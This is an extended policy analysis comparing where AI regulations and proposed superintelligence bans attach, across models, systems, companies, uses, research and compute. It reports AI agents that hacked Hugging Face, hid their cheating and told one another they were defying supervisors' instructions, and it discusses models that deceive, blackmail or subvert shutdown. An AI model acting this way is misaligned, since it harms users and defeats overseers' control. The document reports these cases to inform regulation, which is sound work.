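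A moving threshold would limit how many models the rules cover. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, includes the option of covering any system trained with at least a tenth of the highest training compute at the time. If the largest model used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. But a model would drop out of the rules once a competitor used more than ten times as much compute to train another, even if the older model could still help someone make a biological weapon. A moving threshold therefore suits a law meant to keep officials informed about the most advanced models better than one meant to keep dangerous models away from the public.

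Governments use imperfect thresholds in every field, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a legal research institute's response to the draft California report, points out. It adds that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, so lawmakers need a way to update them.

Outside verification, which Heim and Koessler count among compute's advantages, is still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the UK and the now revoked US executive order on AI all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

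### The case for the system and its use

The UK has taken the opposite approach. Existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was part of a reply to a member of the House of Lords, who asked in September 2026 what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The reply also described international cooperation on research and testing.

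There is a good case for regulating AI by how it is used. A medical regulator knows the harm a missed diagnosis can do, and a financial regulator knows how lenders mistreat customers. Neither needs to know how many operations went into training a model. The same model can summarise emails or help to decide who gets a loan, and only the second use calls for rules about fair lending. Newsom relied on a similar point about high-risk settings in his veto message.

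Rules on use also cover cheap, narrow software that harms people but falls far below any compute or spending threshold, which a law about frontier developers would miss. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

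Yet the committee found serious faults in the UK's arrangements. No single body coordinates the regulators, and some people who are harmed cannot get redress. Large developers are also too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks or prevent harm. A small employer, for instance, can stop using a biased screening tool but probably cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model.

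The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, with responsibility falling on whoever can best prevent the harm. So it does not reject regulation by use. Its strongest criticism is about who has the legal duties, and a law can regulate uses while putting more of those duties on the developer. The EU does this with recruitment software, where the provider has to manage the risks before an employer uses the product.

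Moving the duties in this way does not help when the danger has little to do with how the model is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that deceives or blackmails its users. Its developer may have created the problem in training, and the users have little chance of detecting it. A rule about customers' uses also would not cover five months of research inside a laboratory, unless the law lists AI research as a use.

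Listing uses in advance is also hard. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers designed many regulatory tools for predictive AI, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for generative AI because it is general and adaptable. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays knows what the software is for, but its staff may use a general chatbot for anything from rotas to diagnoses.

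Rules on use are not necessarily lighter, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Better drafting could fix that problem, but any law on uses has to cover far more businesses than a law on frontier developers, and most of those businesses know much less about AI than the developers do.

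### How the California report compares thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four kinds of threshold, gives an example of each from other areas of law, and judges how well each would work for AI.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When the figure is available | The report's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Firms with up to 10 employees need not keep some injury records | Before training | Generally undesirable in its usual forms |
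| The cost of the model, in compute or money | Some factories need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | As an estimate, before training | Compute can be a first filter but should not stand alone |
| The model's test results | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development | Promising, but there is little agreement on which tests to trust |
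| The model's impact, such as its number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny | After release | Promising, but developers may not know the figure |

The report's main objection to developer thresholds is that small companies can build very influential models, as China's DeepSeek did. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also fairly small by some measures, such as headcount. A threshold based on size could miss such companies yet cover a huge retailer that was only experimenting with AI.

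This is a stronger objection to a revenue test than to the test Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, because theirs uses spending on advanced AI research, which is specific to the industry. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to frontier developers, which avoids the problem with the retailer but not the problem with small developers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also discusses whether outsiders can check a measurement. It cites an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded that the law required nothing of them. A threshold based on a developer's own capability tests could fail in the same way, particularly if crossing it brought expensive duties.

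The report mainly recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt small businesses, while one worried about cyberattacks could look at how well a model finds software flaws. According to the report, no single measure is likely to be enough, and officials should be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its cutoff. The EU comes closest to this approach, since the Commission can consider test results and user numbers when it classifies a model.

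None of the four kinds of threshold measures what a system can do once someone has added tools and scaffolding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a definition that does. It covers general-purpose models *and systems* that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would probably include B's product, but it might also include thousands of ordinary assistants built on the same leading models. A law that used this definition would therefore need some way to distinguish systems that add a new ability from those that have only the model's abilities.

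### What each choice catches and misses

The table assumes a model threshold of 10^26 operations, a company threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research, and a list of regulated uses like the EU's. A exceeds the spending threshold.

| Case | Model test | Company test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses its model internally for five months | Yes, if duties begin before release | Yes | Probably not |
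| A spy steals A's training method | No | Yes | No |
| A start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Probably not | Only if someone puts it to a listed use |
| B's agents become good at breaking into computers | Covers A's model, not B's system | No | Not if B sells a general assistant |
| A small program ranks job applicants | No | No | Yes |

If the aim is to inform the public, the company is the best place to start. A developer that reports regularly has to describe its internal use of its models and its security, and nobody first has to decide whether a model is new. But the public learns only what companies must publish, and in California the summaries of internal risks stay confidential. A report on the whole company may also leave out facts that a hospital needs to choose between two products. And a job applicant will find out that software ranked her only if a rule on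 that use requires the employer to tell her.

Reducing risk requires decisions about particular models and systems, such as whether a model is safe to release or whether an agent should have access to a power grid. A law can use a company's research budget or a compute count to identify who must run the tests and guard the weights. But regulators can't decide on release or access from those measures alone, because these decisions have to depend on what the model can do with the tools and computing power people are likely to give it.

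Rules on how AI is used reduce risk when the danger comes from the setting, as in recruitment. They come too late if weights are stolen or an agent escapes during testing, and they are hard to enforce against someone who runs downloaded weights at home. In that last case, the most effective safeguard is a decision made before the developer publishes the weights, but a duty to disclose risks does not by itself give anyone the power to stop publication.

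## What do the proposed bans on superintelligence attach to?

None of the laws now in force in the EU, California or New York would stop a company from building an AI solely because it is too capable. Three proposals made since November 2025 would do so: a draft treaty, a British bill and an American bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the two bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. An older US Senate bill also defines superintelligence, but it would only require developers to submit their systems for testing.

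### A British ban based on power over the state

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026.

The full draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* regulates systems. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour, in response to inputs or changes around it, in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The definition does not mention models. A developer could argue that stored weights do not adapt until software runs them, much as Howard argued about SB 1047. This argument would rarely help the developer, because the bill also punishes work that facilitates a superintelligent system.

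Under clause 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition requires a threat to the state but makes no comparison with human intelligence. A model that proved theorems better than any mathematician would fall outside the definition if it posed no such threat. A much narrower system that could disable military networks and police communications might meet it, even if the system could not hold a conversation.

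An earlier amendment by Sobel, reproduced in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Clause 3 does not require autonomy, so a perfectly obedient system would count if its owner could use it to defeat the police. The British government could not build such a system either, because the prohibition binds the Crown.

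### Resources, skills and accelerants

A prosecutor can hardly wait for a system to show that it can defeat the army. The bill therefore adds rules for three kinds of "precursor", which the Home Secretary would specify in regulations:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs that are essential for developing a superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list compute.
- **Skills** are abilities whose growth suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The list must include hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
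- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The list must include automated AI research and development.

The bill measures compute as the capacity of AI chips, not as the total number of operations in a training run, and it sets no threshold. The Home Secretary would designate major providers, which would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, if known, what it is for. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report if it suspected that someone was using its chips to commit an offence under the bill.

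SB 1047 had similar rules for computing clusters, but they did not apply to a company that trained on its own chips. The British definition of a provider includes anyone who "controls" the resource, so the Home Secretary could designate such a company. The records would also cover chips that only run finished models. If Company B in the earlier example rented British chips from a designated provider to run its 5,000 agents, it would appear in that provider's register even though it had not trained a model.

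A skill counts as a precursor only if the system can use it independently. Any human involvement must be nominal, limited to providing resources or access or following the system's directions, or otherwise too small to amount to meaningful control. For example, an agent that plans a whole cyberattack and asks a person only for a password shows a precursor skill, but a model that writes one piece of code for a hacker who plans and directs the rest of the attack does not.

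The bill does not count as manipulation the ability to persuade people to express opinions or do other things that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression. For example, persuading people to write to their MP would not show that a chatbot has this precursor skill.

Automated AI research covers most of the work of an AI laboratory, including choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, generating training data, changing reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. The work counts only if the AI does a substantial part of it with "material autonomy", which means that the AI determines or materially influences the goals or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore keep using AI for research if a member of staff approved every stage in advance. The bill does not specify how carefully that person must check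 the plan.

Clause 14 makes it a crime to engage in this research intentionally. If Company A's five months of internal research took place in London, and its model chose its own experiments, A would commit the offence without selling anything or building a superintelligence. The EU Act probably requires little of A for the same five months.

But the precursor rules depend on the Home Secretary's regulations, for which the bill sets no deadline. The ban on superintelligence would apply once the Act came into force, three months after becoming law, but the ban on automated research would prohibit nothing until the regulations were made.

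### Intention, recklessness and life sentences

Under clause 7, a person commits the main offence by intentionally doing something designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, or by acting with reckless disregard of the risk of doing so.

Deliberately trying to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitation. On a plain reading, a security firm seems to commit the offence if it trains an agent to break into networks so that it can test its customers' defences. The firm could not rely on its good purpose, because clause 7 rules out any defence based on intended benefits, voluntary codes of practice or links to other research.

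Company B would be in the same position if it intended its scaffolding to make the agents better at hacking. The EU and US laws place almost no requirements on B regarding that ability, but under this bill its founders could go to prison for it.

Recklessness matters more for ordinary developers. Suppose a company trains a new general model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into computers:

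1. Because a precursor skill has materially improved, clause 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating a superintelligence.
2. The prosecutor must still show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have.
3. If the company broke the Home Secretary's rules on precautions, and the breach was connected to the risk, that is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

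The precautions must include filtering training data, not rewarding the model for behaviour that builds precursor skills, and watching for related abilities that might carry over. Because finding flaws in software is part of both writing and attacking it, the presumption in clause 8 would probably apply to many new general models.

Courts must consider a company's extra precautions against developing a superintelligence, but not its measures to manage the risks once one exists. A very secure sandbox might therefore do little to help a company's defence. By contrast, Article 5 of the EU AI Act lets a company sell an image generator that could make illegal pictures if the generator's safeguards are good enough.

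An individual could go to prison for life for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or for automated AI research. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus a daily fine if the offence continues. Company A, with $20 billion in revenue, could be fined up to $2 billion, then about $2.7 million a day. Its maximum fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be $600 million.

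On conviction, the court must also confiscate the relevant weights, partly trained models, datasets, code and hardware, including any copies and backups, and order them destroyed unless investigators need them.

The bill has no size threshold for the duty-holder, so it applies to a student as well as to a large company. Under clause 22, anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence is also guilty of it. To escape liability, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges must consider seniority when sentencing.

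An offence requires activity in the UK, and activity counts if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. A laboratory that designed a model in London and trained it in Texas could be covered. A laboratory that built a superintelligence wholly abroad would not be covered for building it, but would commit an offence if it operated the system in the UK.

The Home Secretary could also give an emergency order to a company that had broken no rule, if a precursor skill in its system was nearing a level that posed a material risk to national security. The order could stop the work for six months and could be renewed after a review. ARI's blueprint for a US federal law would allow only 72 hours before the government had to go to court.

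The draft still contains mistakes. Clause 20 sets the fine for ignoring the required precautions, but it cites clause 13(7), which covers the Home Secretary's reviews, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence.

### The bill's chances in Britain

ControlAI published the text on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the introduction as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbench MP argue for a new law in a short speech. An MP can introduce a bill this way with only a title and supply the text later.

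Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition almost identical to the one in clause 3, so the introduced version is probably close to ControlAI's draft. Parliament does not appear to have printed an official text. It scheduled the second reading, a bill's first full debate, for 13 November, but there seem to be no reports of a debate that day.

The bill has considerable support for a backbench proposal. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also want him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Sobel, in PoliticsHome, mentions a wider coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI.

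Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". That argument explains why clause 3 treats superintelligence as a security threat without trying to measure its intelligence. But the government does not think a ban is the "right approach", and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is exploring narrower measures on national security. Without government support, the bill is very unlikely to become law.

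### An American ban based on human ability

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, and its definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in those three weeks.

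The early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two definitions of superintelligence, and a system had to meet only one. The first covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and the second covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

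Later reports compare the system with humans in different words. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press reporter Cappelletti (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) describes one that outperforms humans in *most* domains or tasks.

If those reports reflect the bill's wording, a system exactly as good as people would have been illegal under the early definition but would not meet the later one. Researchers often call such a system artificial general intelligence, and several leading companies are trying to build it. The change from a broad range of tasks to most tasks would also narrow the definition. An AI that outperformed people at law, programming, chemistry and translation would arguably do so across a broad range, but it might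 still do worse at most of what people do. However, these are journalists' summaries, and "exceeds" could be shorthand.

Neither version of the comparison specifies which people a system must match or beat. An AI might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than an experienced lawyer. If the standard is the average adult at each task, an AI could count as a superintelligence well before it outperformed any expert in their own field.

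The disempowerment test avoids this problem and resembles the British definition. It depends on what a system could do to people, so it could cover a system that was brilliant at strategy and hacking but poor at almost everything else.

### Systems that someone could easily modify

The early summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden human-level abilities, in an attempt to deal with abilities that appear after training. Suppose Company A's model falls short of human performance, but Company B's engineers bring it up to that level in an afternoon by adding memory and a few tools. B's product would be a superintelligence either way, but the modification clause would make A's model one too, so A could break the law before B modified the model.

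The summary did not define "easily". It might mean a change that any programmer can make, or one that costs the developer little compared with the original training. Company C's fine-tuning in the earlier example cost $15 million, which A could easily afford but a university would struggle to pay. The summary also did not exclude changes that nobody has yet discovered. If someone found a cheap new technique next year, a model that was lawful when A trained it could become unlawful without any change to its weights.

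The late-September reports on the bill do not mention the modification clause, so it may have been removed. Its removal would matter a great deal, because the clause is the part of the definition that connects a ban on systems to the models inside them.

### Precursor characteristics

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

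Current systems have shown at least one of these abilities. According to Axios, the more than a thousand OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. If the bill covers any capacity to deceive people, it could prohibit the models behind those agents. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

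A precursor could make a system illegal or only prompt officials to examine it. Casar described a ban, but Stan reports that the bill's official summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Reason's objection is strong against an automatic ban but much weaker if the new regulator only has to investigate, though a developer would still want to know how much deception is too much.

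The sponsors may also want to cover some current systems. On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. Under the early summary, the regulator would have supervised the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a company could keep a system if it could make it safe. The regulator would supervise the destruction of superintelligence itself.

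### A pause that starts with compute

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU uses almost the same threshold to decide which models need extra testing.

Stan reports that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause would have no fixed end date, so a later Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department's staff.

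After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get the department's final approval before releasing a system to the public. These rules use a compute threshold to identify the system and make the company responsible. SB 1047 also imposed duties before training, but it left developers to judge their own safety plans.

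Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a maximum the sponsors compare to penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". President Trump has taken the opposite position, telling the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Cappelletti judged in September that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

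Casar also acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the US government to seek an agreement but would not make the pause conditional on it.

### A treaty on training runs, chips and research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But their main limits do not depend on anyone deciding whether an AI meets that definition. They depend on the size of a training run:

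| Training compute | Rule | Approximate cost at $2 per H100 chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Under $11,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | $11,000 to $1.1 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Over $1.1 million |

The costs assume the same chip speed as the earlier examples. Company A's training run would be 400 times the limit, and the run by the start-up with $100 million in revenue would be 200 times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could lawfully train a model on that scale again, though people could keep using existing models.

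The limits are this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10^24 operations more capable every year, so the parties could change the limits.

The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, such as work on better training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. A limit on compute alone would still let researchers find ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. Inspectors would use interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to check what researchers were doing.

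To enforce the compute limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Inspectors would first check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. The treaty would thus regulate physical objects, which are easier to count than abilities because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers.

The duties would fall on governments, led by the United States and China, which would have to control companies and laboratories through their own laws. Countries that refused to join the coalition could face sanctions and export controls, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

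Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This supports the people who told Casar that a domestic pause needs an international agreement, though the estimate dates from 2025. They accept that the treaty they propose would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. No government has put the treaty forward for negotiation.

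### A bill that tests systems instead of banning them

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool" in the field of AI. Under this definition a model is a system, whereas the EU AI Act distinguishes between the two.

The main duties apply to "advanced" systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies one for interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. In the earlier example, Company A would be covered from the beginning. Company C would probably be covered for fine-tuning A's weights, although SB 53 does not cover it.

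B might be covered too. Its product is a program built on a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and adding tools, memory and thousands of cooperating copies looks like a substantial modification. B could reply that it trained nothing and left the model itself unchanged. Still, the loose definition gives officials a better chance of examining B's product than the EU's careful one does.

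Each developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data, model weights or other information on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Release means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A system used only internally would therefore not count as released, but its developer would still have to take part in testing.

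The bill does not require a system to pass the tests. A developer that had cooperated could lawfully release its model even after receiving a report that the model was extremely dangerous. The department would send Congress recommendations, which could include nationalisation as an option for dealing with superintelligence.

S. 2938 seems to be the source of some of the wording in the Sanders-Casar summary. It too covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain characteristics, and it too refers to AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. But it requires all three of the following:

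- the AI can let software operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can let software match or exceed people across most domains or tasks;
- it could let software change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence initially defined it more broadly than S. 2938, which would only study it. The bill's September summary required only human-level ability or the power to disempower humanity. An AI that equalled people at most tasks but could not modify itself would have been illegal under that definition, but would not count as a superintelligence under S. 2938.

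Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. This bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### From named systems to things officials can observe

| Proposal and rule | Regulated object | Duty-holder | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill: main ban | A system able to defeat state authorities | Anyone, including individual staff | Working towards it, recklessly risking it, deploying it or operating it |
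| UK bill: skills | Abilities such as independent hacking | AI developers | Developing a system; deliberate improvement falls under the main ban |
| UK bill: accelerants | Automated AI research | Anyone | Doing the research |
| UK bill: resources | AI computing capacity | Designated providers | Designation by the Home Secretary |
| Sanders-Casar: main ban | A system better than people at most tasks, or able to disempower humanity | People and companies | Development or deployment |
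| Sanders-Casar: pause and charter | A system trained with at least 10^25 operations | AI companies | The law taking effect; later, development and release |
| Draft treaty | Training runs, chips and research | Governments, which must control developers | Starting a run above 10^22 operations; using chips; doing restricted research |
| S. 2938 (no ban) | A model, program or tool trained with more than 10^26 operations | Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies it | Starting a training run; release |

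Both bills ban a kind of system and add rules about things officials can observe before anyone builds such a system, such as the amount of compute, a growing ability to hack, or a laboratory that lets AI run its experiments. The treaty relies almost entirely on such rules. Its limit of 10^24 operations would work even if the parties never agreed on what superintelligence meant.

The rules on research apply to an activity, whereas the EU Act, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a model, a system, its use or a company. Under clause 14 of the British bill, a two-person start-up and a company with $20 billion in revenue would commit the same offence by letting an AI direct its own research, whatever model they used and whether or not the research succeeded.

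## Where should a ban on superintelligence attach?

The British and American bills and the draft treaty each combine several kinds of rule. A legislature starting from scratch could attach a ban to a model, a system, a company, an activity such as automated AI research, or inputs such as chips and the computation used in a training run.

Whether the ban attaches to models, systems or developers, it should meet six requirements. It should apply before anyone has built superintelligence, and it should cover abilities that appear only when someone combines several parts. No one should be able to avoid it by splitting, renaming or modifying a product. It has to specify who is responsible, a court has to be able to establish a breach, and harmless AI should stay legal.

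The table gives a rough verdict on each choice if a legislature relied on it alone.

| | Model | System | Company | Activity | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies early enough | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers combined abilities | No | Yes | Only inside covered companies | Partly | Only if computation at the time of use counts |
| Survives splitting and modification | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
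| Names someone responsible | Until someone modifies the model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A court can prove a breach | Compute, yes; ability, with difficulty | With difficulty | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Leaves harmless AI alone | Partly | Yes, if the definition is narrow | No | Poorly | Poorly |

None of the five options does everything a ban needs to do. A ban on systems comes closest to describing what people fear, but it applies too late, which is a serious fault when people may be unable to switch the system off.

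### Why a ban cannot wait for a sale

The EU's rules for models mostly begin when a model reaches the market. A ban with the same trigger would miss a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory before it had any customers. The American bill avoids this problem because, according to Reason, it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system, inside or outside a company. The ban on possession seems to cover even a person who had downloaded a model's weights before the law passed.

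Rules on how people use AI also come too late. Lord Clement-Jones (2026), in *Superintelligent AI*, a House of Lords debate, criticised British ministers for regulating the use of AI tools rather than their development. He argued that once a system surpasses humans in every domain, humans will no longer be able to control it. This assumes that a superintelligence would resist control. But a rule on use would also do little to restrain the owner of an obedient one, who might be able to use it to resist enforcement.

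Exemptions for small companies are also harder to defend in a ban. California and New York use a revenue test to spare smaller developers paperwork, which is reasonable in a disclosure law. In a ban, the same test would allow a developer with low enough revenue to build a superintelligence.

The company is still the obvious party to hold responsible, because it has money, records and managers whom a court can punish. But a large developer can comply with SB 53 by reporting an enormous risk and then taking it. Its reports would help officials decide where to look, but a ban must also specify what the company may not do.

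Compute thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they set a clear limit that may have little to do with danger. They do give officials notice before training starts. The bluntest input rule is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could still train models in existing centres.

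### Following an ability from one company to another

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, Axios reports. It would be hard to describe what went wrong in a rule about a single model, because part of the danger came from many copies working together. Before the attack, Ball and Ramakrishnan had similarly asked whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

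A ban therefore has to treat all components that work together as a single system. This also prevents two firms from evading the ban by splitting a system between them, with one running the half that makes plans and the other running the half that breaks into computers.

The ban must then specify which company is responsible. SB 1047's derivative clause would always have left somebody responsible, but Company A, from the earlier example, could have been held responsible for an invention that Company B made a year later. The EU's modifier rule can move responsibility to the company that changed the model, but the rule is based mainly on training compute, and B's scaffolding uses no training compute.

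A ban could combine the useful parts of both. The company that adds the forbidden ability would be responsible for it, however little compute it used. The supplier of the model would share responsibility if it should have foreseen the result. The "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" test in the EU's prohibition on nudification apps would suit this. For example, A should expect customers to give its model a web browser, but not to use a technique that nobody had thought of.

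### Only the finished system has the forbidden ability

The hardest problem is that prevention has to start before a system has the forbidden ability, but the ability can be demonstrated only in a finished system. Testing during training only partly helps. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model's abilities may be indeterminate until training ends, and perhaps even afterwards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar problem. It bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, even if the chemical is not on its lists of particular chemicals or had not been invented when countries signed. The lists are used for monitoring. A plant that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical has to declare it and may have to admit inspectors, but the chemical can still be legal for uses such as making ink.

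AI is harder to regulate this way. Chemists know which chemicals make a nerve agent, but nobody knows which abilities would produce a superintelligence, and the likely ones are ordinary, such as repairing software. Any list of warning signs will therefore cover a lot of harmless AI.

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, exactly one of which could defeat a government. The test catches a dangerous system 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will flag about 50 harmless systems and probably the dangerous one, so each flagged system has roughly a one-in-fifty chance of being dangerous. That chance is high enough to justify stopping work for a month to investigate, but far too low to justify sending anyone to prison.

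Both bills nevertheless allow prison sentences on the basis of a warning sign. ControlAI's British draft allows them for anyone who deliberately improves a listed AI skill. The American bill, as Reason describes it, outlaws any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' press release says today's models automate such research.

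### What a layered rule would say

A legislature could keep the prohibition narrow and use warning signs to decide when a developer has to stop and ask. In plain words, the rule might be:

1. Nobody may build, keep or run an AI system that could defeat a national government's efforts to stop it, whether the system acts alone or on its owner's orders. All the models, tools and copies that work together count as one system.
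2. This applies to every person and company, whatever their size. Whoever adds the forbidden ability is responsible, and so is a supplier that should have foreseen it. Companies under common control count as one.
3. Anyone planning a training run above a set amount of compute must tell the regulator beforehand, and explain when they will test the model and what results would make them stop.
4. The developer must test the model during training and again before putting it to work, even internally, with the best tools and scaffolding available. If it reaches a published warning level, such as running a whole AI research programme without human direction, the developer must pause, report the result and wait for permission to continue.
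5. A company that builds on someone else's model has the same duty to test and pause if it runs many copies together or deliberately improves an ability on the warning list.
6. Prison is for people who knowingly or recklessly build, keep or run a forbidden system, or who defy an order to stop. A company that misses a checkpoint pays a fine. One that promptly reports an accidental result has some protection.

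The prohibition depends on power over governments, as the British definition does, because a comparison with human intelligence would cover too much. Compute appears only in the third rule, where a mistake means some paperwork for a developer. A dangerous system would still be illegal if it stayed below the compute threshold.

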